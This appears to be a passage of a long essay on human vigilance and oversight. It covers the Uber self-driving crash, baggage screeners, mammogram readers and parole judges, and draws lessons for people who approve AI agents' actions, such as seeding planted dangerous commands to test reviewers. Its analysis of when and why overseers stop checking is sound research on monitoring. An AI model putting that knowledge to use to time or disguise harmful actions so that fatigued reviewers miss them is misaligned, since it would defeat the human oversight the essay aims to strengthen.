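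The safety driver had already completed the 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the car driving itself. She had got home from work at 3:15 a.m., travelled to Tucson and back during the day, and started her shift at 7:30 p.m. She had had time for seven hours' sleep. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue and ruled it out as a factor, relying on interviews, phone records and witness accounts because nobody had measured her alertness. She had been driving for about 45 minutes when the crash happened.

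Vasquez put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and it streamed a television show for the whole trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes.

| Seconds before impact | The driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
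| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that will stay out of the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision, but holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
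| 0.02 | Vasquez's steering switches it off | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

An attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and street lights lit the road well enough. The NTSB calculated that such a driver would have had between two and four seconds to see her and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

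### What Uber had changed

When Vasquez started training, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver, reasoning that the new tablet had made recording simple. The change also let the company run more cars. General Motors' affiliate Cruise still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

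Uber also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the car's sensors worked perfectly. In the simulations, the emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

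Uber's system held back hard braking for one second after predicting a collision, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the system gave her no alarm.

Uber relied heavily on the one driver in each car but rarely monitored that driver. Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors seldom watched the video unless someone had reported a possible violation. Even with these limited checks, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

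### How reliability leads to less checking

The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which develops gradually. At first the operator watches closely and the system works. Because watching takes effort and reveals no problems, the operator begins to look away. This seems safe, since a rare failure is unlikely to happen during any particular glance away. The operator gets no sign that they are checking too little until the system fails, and then has to look up, work out what is happening and act. At 44 mph, Vasquez's car traveled about 65 feet for each second this took.

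In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested part of this account with 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch the ones the software missed. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions for half of that group and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

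People with the alternating software soon caught more than 80% of what it missed, while people with the constant software kept detecting few of its misses. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the software off, so participants had to catch everything themselves. The constant group's detection rate improved but never reached the alternating group's.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), a later study of 40 people, found that the gap in failure detection opened after about 20 minutes. The gap disappeared when participants only had to watch the gauges, and they then detected failures very well regardless of how the software behaved.

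These experiments only partly support the NTSB's account. The NTSB wrote that the better an automated system is, the more complacent its operator is likely to become. But in the 1992 experiment, people whose software caught 14 malfunctions did about as well as people whose software caught 9. Their performance depended instead on whether the software's reliability varied. The comparison probably involved only six people in each group, and even the better software failed twice every ten minutes, so it is weak evidence about systems that go for days without a serious failure.

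The finding about a single task counts against Uber's decision to give the driver two jobs. It explains less about this crash, because Vasquez had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes and had chosen the task that was competing for her attention.

More experience would probably not have helped the driver. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

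### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers create jobs like the safety driver's without meaning to. Designers automate whatever they can, she wrote, and leave the operator to watch the machine and do the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

"Ironies of Automation" argues from Mackworth's experiments that even a motivated person cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm is therefore needed to monitor the display, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Uber's rule about hovering hands had the same purpose and the same weakness, since a driver can hold the posture while looking elsewhere.

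Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check it. If the system fails, that person has to take over without having followed events closely. In manually run plants, operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators also lose practice when a system rarely fails, so she concluded that the most successful systems may require the most operator training.

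Bainbridge called monitoring for rare failures "humanly impossible", which overstates her evidence. Mackworth's participants still caught most of the signals after half an hour. Bainbridge was right to worry about the worker as well as the errors. She described the job as "very boring but very responsible", and that boredom strains the operator even on nights when nothing goes wrong.

Her point about alarms fits the Tempe crash best. About 19 minutes before the impact, the car sounded an alert because its driving system was disengaging, and Vasquez took the wheel three seconds later, so she could respond quickly when alerted. An operator who has learned to expect an alert when the car requires intervention may well stop looking for trouble without one, although one incident can't establish that Vasquez reasoned this way. The point about fading skills hardly applies, because the situation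 required only braking, and the NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor.

### Individual fault and job design

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). KTNV reported that the plea agreement allowed the offence to become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

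There is a strong case that Vasquez was at fault. Uber banned phones, and Arizona law forbids drivers from watching video. She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the records contradicted both statements. The law journal article questions whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but an attentive driver would not have needed to, and Vasquez had been looking away for much of the trip.

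The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, also saw "complacency" in the company because it had dropped the second person in the car when testing seemed to be going well.

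Complacency is one possible explanation for what Vasquez did. But people also use phones in cars they drive themselves, and she started the show before she had seen the car perform well that night. Video of her earlier shifts might have shown whether she looked away more as she repeated the loop, but there is no evidence that Uber reviewed any. Uber had already caught 18 other drivers using phones, so it knew that a written rule was not enough. Whatever a court decides about one driver, a company planning its next thousand shifts has to assume that some of its drivers will stop watching.

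### What test programmes did afterwards

The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require developers to submit safety reports before testing on public roads, and check whether each report includes adequate monitoring of drivers' attention. It asked Arizona to require developers to submit an application with a plan for dealing with inattentive drivers. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its rules.

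Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a compulsory break after two hours. Before the crash, it had allowed ten hours of driving and required a break only after four and a half. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped suppressing emergency braking by its own system.

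In guidance published in July 2018, Pennsylvania asked for either two people in cars tested above 25 mph or extra training for a driver working alone. By late 2019, every developer testing in the state used two people.

The new limits on hours would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because Vasquez was only 45 minutes into her drive. The camera would have been more likely to prevent it. Seven of her glances away from the road in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, and a chime or a call from a supervisor might have ended the habit weeks earlier. A second person might have seen Herzberg or objected to the television show, but two people can also come to trust a reliable car. Emergency braking does not depend on anyone's attention, and in Volvo's simulations it usually prevented the collision by itself.

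### Why attention costs more as failures get rarer

Economists have reached a similar conclusion. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people checking an AI system rises sharply as the system becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus, B, whenever an AI system's final output is correct. A careful check costs the reviewer effort worth c and catches an error with probability q. If the system makes an error with probability p, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by p × q. The reviewer gains from checking only if

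B ≥ c / (p × q)

If a check takes $1 worth of effort and catches 90% of errors, the bonus for a correct output has to be about $11 to make checking worthwhile when one output in ten is wrong. When one in a thousand is wrong, the bonus has to be about $1,111, and the employer pays it almost every time because almost every output is correct. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this. If pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the system's error rate approaches zero.

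An employer could pay only for errors caught, which would cost about $1 per output on average. But the reviewer would check about 1,100 outputs for each payment, and could collect the same money with no effort by flagging everything. Better-targeted bonuses can work. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses that changed with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load and reduced the number of tasks people completed.

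According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a company facing these costs may rationally delay using AI, accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The initiative recommends systems that are predictably weak at certain tasks, so that people know when to look. Uber's software was consistently weak at handling people crossing outside crosswalks, and its drivers met such people routinely, but the car gave no signal when the software could not consistently classify an object. A warning when the software first detected an "unknown object" would have given Vasquez about five seconds to respond. Such warnings would also have gone off for many harmless objects, which could have taught drivers to ignore them.

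Vasquez already had stronger reasons than a bonus to watch the road, since a crash could kill someone and using a phone could get her fired. Both must have seemed unlikely on any given night, because the car nearly always drove without trouble and supervisors rarely looked at the video. With a camera that detects inattention, an employer can respond the same day instead of waiting for a failure. But the camera records only where the driver is looking, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

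## Airport baggage screeners and the 20-minute limit

Airports go further than a driver-facing camera and test whether screeners notice threats. They insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags and record whether the screener finds them. Researchers have analysed more than a million of these tests from ordinary shifts, so they can check a limit on working time against actual misses.

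### The job and the rule

A screener looks at an X-ray image of a bag and either lets the bag through or sends it for a second search, often by hand. Buser explains in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023) that the list of prohibited items is long and changes as new threats appear. Bombs and knives vary widely in shape and material, and harmless objects often overlap them in the image.

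Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), a person screening cabin bags should "normally" review images continuously for no more than 20 minutes, and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. The limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. Screeners usually spend the time away on other checkpoint jobs, such as searching bags by hand or helping passengers unload their belongings. The regulation is still in force, with minor amendments from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026).

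*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) traces the 20-minute limit to vigilance research, although its only source for this is a conversation with an airport security expert. If the expert is right, regulators applied a finding about signals that vanish in an instant to images that stay on the screen for many seconds. Either way, the limit does not come from tests of screeners. American screeners work for 30 minutes at a time, with about an hour between sessions. Speed and colleagues could not establish where the 30-minute figure came from, though people who defend it usually cite the same vigilance research.

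Airports have a practical reason to question the limit. Some now send X-ray images to a quiet room away from the checkpoint, so screeners lose time walking between the two every 20 minutes.

### Planting threats in real bags

Airports test screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software picks between 1% and 4% of bags at random and adds a stored X-ray picture of a prohibited item to each image. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the threat was a planted picture, a message immediately identifies it as a test, and the screener checks the bag again without the picture in case there is also a real threat. A message also appears if the screener misses a planted threat. The software logs every result, so the airport can track each screener's hit rate for years.

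EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on these scores, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

The method usually can't measure false alarms. An airport can count the bags a screener sends for a second search, but many of those bags contain a large bottle of water or a laptop that should have come out, and the screener was right to stop them. Most studies of working screeners therefore can't distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a stricter criterion for stopping a bag.

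### Why people miss rare threats

Planted threats also make targets more common. Real bombs and guns rarely turn up at a checkpoint, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call the share of items that contain a target the prevalence.

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had 71 professional screeners search simulated cabin bags in two one-hour sessions, three to five weeks apart. One bag in eight held a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in two did in the other. When threats were rarer, screeners caught a smaller share of them but raised fewer false alarms and decided faster. The main change was that they needed stronger evidence before reporting a threat.

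The screeners knew the prevalence in advance, but instructions alone did not shift their criterion, which took about 20 minutes of screening actual bags to settle. People who review an AI agent's actions may likewise set their criterion by the actions they see, regardless of what they learned about the risks in training.

The simulation also exposed a problem with d′, the usual measure of sensitivity. By that measure, screeners became better at telling threats from harmless bags when threats were rarer, which is hard to believe of people who were also spending less time on each bag. The formula for d′ assumes that people's impressions vary as much for harmless items as for harmful ones. In baggage screening, impressions of bags with threats vary more. Buser therefore recommends a related measure, dₐ, which gives less weight to false alarms:

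dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread of impressions for harmless bags divided by the spread for bags with threats. The simulation gave a value of 0.65. If the spreads were equal, s would be 1 and dₐ would equal d′.

Suppose a screener catches 90% of threats with 20% false alarms when threats are common, and 78% with 5% false alarms when they are rare. The screener's d′ rises from 2.1 to 2.4, but dₐ stays at about 2.2. A manager relying on d′ would conclude that the screener had improved, when the screener had only become more reluctant to flag bags.

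Airports hope that planted threats will counteract this reluctance by making threats seem less rare. The logic is sound, but the simulation doesn't show how well the practice works at rates of 1% to 4%, since even its rarer threats appeared in 12.5% of bags.

### Working past 20 minutes

The 2020 simulation also tested whether breaks help. One group took ten minutes off after every 20 minutes of screening, as the EU rule requires, and the other worked through the hour. Neither group's performance declined. Sensitivity rose slightly after the first 20 minutes, perhaps because people were warming up, and breaks made no difference to hits or false alarms. But Buser and colleagues found that screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress, which hit rates alone would not have shown.

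A 2019 experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues had a similar result on accuracy with people who were new to screening. Their participants also searched simulated bags for an hour. Some took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, some took a five-minute break, and some rested whenever they chose. Chavaillaz and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the schedules and concluded that airports could let screeners decide when to rest. Neither experiment can show what happens to people who work such hours every day.

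Longer sessions change how people search. In *Temporal Effects in a Security Inspection Task*, Ghylin, Drury and colleagues tested certified screeners for four hours or 1,000 images. Between the first hour and the fourth, hits and false alarms both fell while sensitivity stayed the same, so the screeners had become more reluctant to flag a threat. This shift can start much sooner. In *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search*, Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues had 695 non-screeners search simulated bags for 20 or 30 minutes. They too became faster and more inclined to answer that a bag held no threat.

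The best test of longer sessions ran for four months at an international airport. Civil aviation authorities allowed it on condition that it stop immediately if it put security at risk. Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners to work for up to 60 minutes or for the usual 20, and analysed 22 people in the 60-minute group and 19 in the 20-minute group. The screeners worked in a quiet room near the checkpoint and examined 436,512 images in total.

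| | Allowed up to 60 minutes | Usual 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average session | 34.7 minutes | 20.8 minutes |
| Planted threats caught | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Bags sent for a second search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The groups did not differ reliably in hits, searches or speed. Within the longer sessions, the hit rate fell over time only when screeners went through images quickly. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could allow sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if trials elsewhere, including at noisy checkpoints, give the same result.

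The trial supports 35-minute sessions much better than 60-minute ones. Screeners could stop when they felt tired or unfocused, and they ended at least 129 of the 1,170 longer sessions early for reasons of their own. The results from late in the hour therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. A fixed 60-minute session would also keep tired screeners working. Fifteen of the screeners answered questions afterwards, and on average they said that the work became difficult after about 39 minutes and that the ideal session was about 32 minutes.

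Being able to stop may also have protected the screeners. Unlike the people who worked through the hour in the simulation, they reported no more distress than the control group and felt more engaged. However, they knew they were taking part in something new, which can raise engagement by itself.

Feedback could also have kept the screeners alert. Based on averages from Buser and colleagues, each screener in the longer condition saw a planted threat about every six minutes, then learned from a message whether they had caught it. Reviewers who get no feedback might decline sooner than these screeners did.

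The trial was also too small to detect a slight decline, because the longer sessions supplied only about 6,300 planted threats for the analysis. Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, had a hundred times as many, from 1,482 screeners at a European airport over two years. Their sessions normally lasted about 20 minutes, and the hit rate fell with time even within those sessions. In their model, the hit rate of roughly 87% fell by only about 0.3 percentage points for each standard deviation of time into a session.

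The workplace affected detection more than time on task did. The same screeners caught 1.14 percentage points more of the planted threats in a quiet remote room than beside the conveyor belt, which meant 8.7% fewer misses. Noise, impatient passengers or some other difference between the two settings could explain this. Latscha and colleagues think that screeners who can't see a queue may also be readier to send a bag for a second search. Differences between individual screeners were larger than the effect of either the workplace or time on task.

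### Pace as well as duration

These results don't identify 20 minutes as a threshold. The best evidence for a limit near that point comes from busy checkpoints. In 2016 Meuter and Lacherez analysed how often screeners detected planted threats at an airport where sessions lasted up to 30 minutes. The hit rate held steady when screeners examined fewer than the median of 5.4 images a minute. Above that pace it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The miss rate therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%, and most of the increase came after 20 minutes, when the EU rule would have required screeners to switch to another task.

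In the field trial by Buser and colleagues, the same combination of long sessions and high pace lowered the hit rate, and Latscha and colleagues also found a steeper decline at high pace. A limit set only in minutes doesn't account for pace. In 20 minutes, a screener makes 60 decisions at three images a minute and 160 at eight. The European rule partly accounts for pace, since it applies only while the flow of images is uninterrupted, but its limit is the same whether the images arrive slowly or quickly.

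The cause of the misses is less clear, because screeners partly set their own pace. All of these studies measured load by how many images a person got through, so someone who skims will appear to have a heavy load. Pace varied widely in an American experiment, in which Speed and colleagues had 187 officers at six airports examine simulated bags for two hours without a break. The officers got through an average of 467 bags each, but the slowest examined only 85, at about 85 seconds per bag, while the fastest examined all 1,000 available, at about 7 seconds or less. If haste causes the misses, a slower conveyor belt will help screeners who are rushed by the queue, but not those who rush by habit.

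That experiment could have shown how detection changes over two hours, since it recorded false alarms and eye movements as well as hits. But at a 2019 presentation, Speed and colleagues said they could not share the results. In their earlier summary of research on American screeners, much of it sensitive, performance fell over time in some studies, rose in others and stayed level in the rest.

Rubinstein proposed in 2020 that people who search for a long time unconsciously save effort by spending less time on each image, and so flag fewer of them. The effect would be stronger when images come quickly, because there is more effort to save. This explanation fits the field trial, in which screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a second search as a session went on. Older explanations of the vigilance decrement fit less well. Monotony should harm performance most when few images arrive,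 and depleted attention should make people slower.

Latscha and colleagues found that as sessions went on, screeners spent less time on the planted threats they missed, while the time they took to catch one hardly changed. They seem to have been giving up the search sooner. This supports the suggestion by Mitchell and colleagues that shrinking review times can reveal fading attention in people who oversee AI, although looking at a picture for a few seconds is very different from reading a command or a page of code.

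Employers should likewise record how many approval requests a person has handled and how fast, as well as how long they have been working. A 20-minute limit would do little for a reviewer who answers a request every two seconds.

### What a seeded test for AI reviewers would need

Screeners in the field trial caught about 86% of planted threats, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. The jobs differ too much to attribute that gap to planted tests. Screeners are trained and certified, and an X-ray image usually contains the evidence they need, whereas a permission prompt may not. But screeners know that another planted threat is probably minutes away and that their performance is being tracked. Most people who approve an agent's actions have no such reason to keep looking.

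Buser and colleagues compared almost 1.2 million planted threats, seen by 728 screeners over four years, with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the planted threats were also more likely to pass the covert tests. Screeners overall caught only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted ones. Some planted images are too easy because they look artificial, and in another study screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. A company could use planted problems to compare reviewers, prompts or times of day, but a 90% score would not mean that reviewers catch 90% of real harm.

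Scores also become more reliable with more tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people and the rest was chance. That is enough to compare groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took 214 planted threats on average, and 0.9 took 481. If a person reviews 200 AI requests a day and 2% of them are planted, reaching 0.7 would take five weeks of work and reaching 0.9 would take about six months. These threat counts come from tests with X-ray images, and the number needed may differ for planted commands.

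Detecting fatigue takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall as large as the one Meuter and Lacherez saw, from 94% to 87%, a company would need about 270 planted problems early in sessions and 270 late, even if every result were independent. One reviewer would take too long to supply that many, so the company would have to combine results from a team. It would also have to place the problems at random points and record the pace of work before each one.

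Planted problems become less useful as people learn to recognise them. At the airport in the four-year study, the average hit rate rose over time until scores near the maximum no longer separated good screeners from very good ones. As a result, the number of planted threats needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. People reviewing AI might similarly learn the style of planted commands, especially if one person or one model wrote them all.

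A planted test also needs harmless items that look suspicious, and the American experiment is a good model for making them. Its designers X-rayed 99 bags that each contained a threat, then removed the threat and X-rayed the same bags again. Similarly, a person reviewing an AI's commands might see one that deletes a folder of customer records and, on a different day, a nearly identical one that deletes temporary files. A reviewer who refuses both is reacting to deletion in general and has not recognized which command is harmful.

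Feedback may keep people alert, but the airport psychologist Adrian Schwaninger has warned that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that nothing was planted. A reviewer who flags a command and learns that it was not a test could make the same mistake. Airports therefore also run covert tests, which are not revealed as tests during the check. An AI company could do the same, provided that the dangerous action can't run even if someone approves it. The covert tests should include subtle errors, such as the one-frame shift in the fruit-fly data, because a reviewer who practises only on commands that delete folders may not get better at spotting anything else.

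## Mammogram readers, triage nurses and judges

Doctors and radiographers who read screening mammograms, like baggage screeners, look through a long series of X-ray images for the few that show something dangerous. But mammogram readers have far more training, and the health service later learns about many of the cancers they missed. Breast screening is therefore a good place to test whether expert judgment gets worse over a session.

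### The English breast-screening trial

In England, two qualified readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group settles it. Both readers normally work through a batch in the same order, so if their attention fades, both are least alert for the women at the end. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested a simple remedy, having one reader work through the batch backwards.

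The trial ran at 46 screening centres, for a year at nearly all of them, and included 360 readers and about 1.2 million women. Just before a reader opened a batch, software randomly assigned its two readers to work through it in the same order or in opposite orders. The median batch held 35 women. In half of the same-order batches, both readers worked backwards so that nobody could guess the group from the direction.

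| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled for tests | 24,681 (4.14%) | 24,894 (4.17%) |
| Readers disagreed | 20,471 (3.43%) | 20,793 (3.48%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues designed the trial to detect five extra cancers per 10,000 women. The 95% confidence interval ran from two fewer to four more, so a gain that large is unlikely.

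Reversing the order can only help if readers get worse as they go, so the researchers also looked at individual readers, in an analysis they had not planned. A reader was about as likely to detect a cancer at the 40th case as at the first. But the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, which means readers were raising fewer false alarms.

### Sessions of up to 200 women

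Many readers go through several batches without stopping. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the trial's data, following readers through mammograms from as many as 200 women since their last break of at least 20 minutes. It also included the cancers found in the three years after screening, which the first analysis could not include.

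The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th woman, after adjustment for age and screening history. The researchers calculated that this difference amounts to 28,400 unnecessary recalls in a programme that screens two million women a year. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and cancer detection did not change significantly. The researchers concluded that screening programmes should let experts read up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish.

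The evidence for steady detection is weaker at 200 cases than at 40, though. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women, with a confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8% (from a 21% fall to a 3% rise), so a modest decline would fit these data well.

Norwegian researchers did find one. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The hit and false alarm rates below come from their model, and d′ follows from those rates. (Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity", which here means d′.)

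| Position since last break | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 88.6% | 5.2% | 2.83 |
| 60th | 87.7% | 4.8% | 2.82 |
| 150th | 85.9% | 4.1% | 2.82 |
| 300th | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.78 |

The radiologists caught fewer cancers late in a session, but their ability to tell cancers from healthy breasts (d′) barely changed. Nearly all of the decline seems to come from a stricter criterion for calling a mammogram suspicious. If impressions of cancers vary more than impressions of healthy breasts, as happens with threats in baggage screening, the radiologists also became slightly worse at telling the two apart. The hit rates are too high throughout the session, because Backmann and colleagues counted a cancer as missed only if the other reader had flagged it.

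In the Norwegian data, cancers were about twice as common among the first three cases of a session as among those after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or the first reader had sometimes pointed out worrying images, which the next radiologist then read first. They excluded those positions from the model. A simple comparison of early and late cases would have shown a large drop in cancers found, much of it due to this sorting.

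### Why experts decline so little

In 2016, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues considered whether the batches were too short, since 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes. Their later analysis makes this less likely, because 200 cases take most readers around two hours.

Control over the pace is a more plausible explanation. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader decides, and a tired reader can slow down or stop. Because readers can stop, results from late in a session come from people who felt able to continue, as in the airport trial of longer sessions. Expertise may also help. Readers in England must examine at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and take an annual test, but the mammogram trial included no novices for comparison.

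Readers also start out very willing to recall women. In the trial, only about one recalled woman in five had cancer. A reader who becomes a little stricter mostly stops recalling women with very faint signs, few of whom have cancer. The 2024 analysis suggests that becoming stricter may increase missed cancers more among Norwegian radiologists, because they start from a different balance between misses and false alarms.

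Having a second reader can't explain why detection held steady, because the analysis of individuals counted only the first reader's decisions. But it does make the programme less dependent on any one person's alertness. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018) covers 99,013 Dutch mammograms, which two people read without seeing each other's decisions. One reader found 616 cancers, and the second found another 82 but added 612 recalls. A second check is most useful when it misses different things from the first, and Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing that its classifier had missed.

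### Long shifts

Backmann and colleagues cite experiments in which radiologists' hit rates fell over sets of 60 to 100 chest, bone or CT images, but not over shorter sets of mammograms. They also cite a study in which breast radiologists' hits and false alarms both fell over the course of a day.

The clearest signs of more errors come from long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology*, a 2019 review, describes a study by Ruutiainen and colleagues of ten trainee radiologists working shifts of more than ten hours. In the last two hours, 2% of their preliminary reports differed in some major way from the final ones, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. Hanna and colleagues examined 2.9 million scans and found more major discrepancies on long or busy shifts and towards the end of a shift.

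Neither study assigned shifts at random, and a busy shift may also bring harder cases. But doctors in the eleventh hour of work may be short of sleep as well as tired of the task. The mammogram studies provide little evidence about that, and reading well for two hours is no evidence that the same person will read well after ten hours.

### The parole judges

Much of the popular belief that judgment worsens over a day comes from a study of Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges over 50 days. Each judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with breaks for a snack and lunch. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal.

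Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had mentally drained the judges, who then chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Refusals did take less time, averaging 5.2 minutes against 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long.

The comparison is valid only if the order of cases is arbitrary. In a reply the same year, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported from interviews that it was not, because prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. Such prisoners win parole less often. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they controlled for whether prisoners had a lawyer. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was still as large.

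Glöckner's own objection concerns the length of cases. Suppose a judge never tires, but avoids starting a case that looks too long to finish before lunch. Favourable rulings take longer, so fewer of them fit into the time left. In Glöckner's simulation, with five minutes to go, 46% of the cases heading for refusal would still fit but only 12% of those heading for approval. If 36% of all requests deserve approval, only about 13% of the cases that still fit will get it:

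(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

The approval rate falls sharply before each break even though the judge applies the same standard all day. It recovers after lunch because the long cases come first in the next session. Danziger and colleagues also dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, which exaggerates the fall.

The scheduling explanation works only if judges have some idea of how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges knew nothing about the next case in advance. Without that foresight, the simulated approval rate fell by only about 15 percentage points. Glöckner estimates that scheduling could produce a fall of 15 to 45 points, but accepts that it can't explain everything, particularly the high approval rate first thing in the morning.

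Two of the original researchers have since studied the same parole system with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analyzed 804 rulings and found that approvals fell from about 60% to 30% over a session. With other factors held constant, each case since the last break lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. Prisoners heard later in a session were again less likely to have lawyers, but 11 other characteristics did not vary with case order, and the decline persisted when the researchers compared only prisoners with the same representation. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that planning around breaks was the main cause.

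So case order probably does affect decisions in these hearings, but by much less than the famous figure. The pattern may not hold elsewhere. Meier and colleagues mention a study of asylum courts that found the opposite, with judges less likely to grant the earlier applications. A lower approval rate also doesn't show that judges were making more mistakes, since nobody knows which prisoners should have gone free. Meier and colleagues do find that prisoners who appeared later were more likely to return to prison, and they attribute this to the longer time served. If they are right, some of the late refusals did harm.

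### Nurses on the telephone

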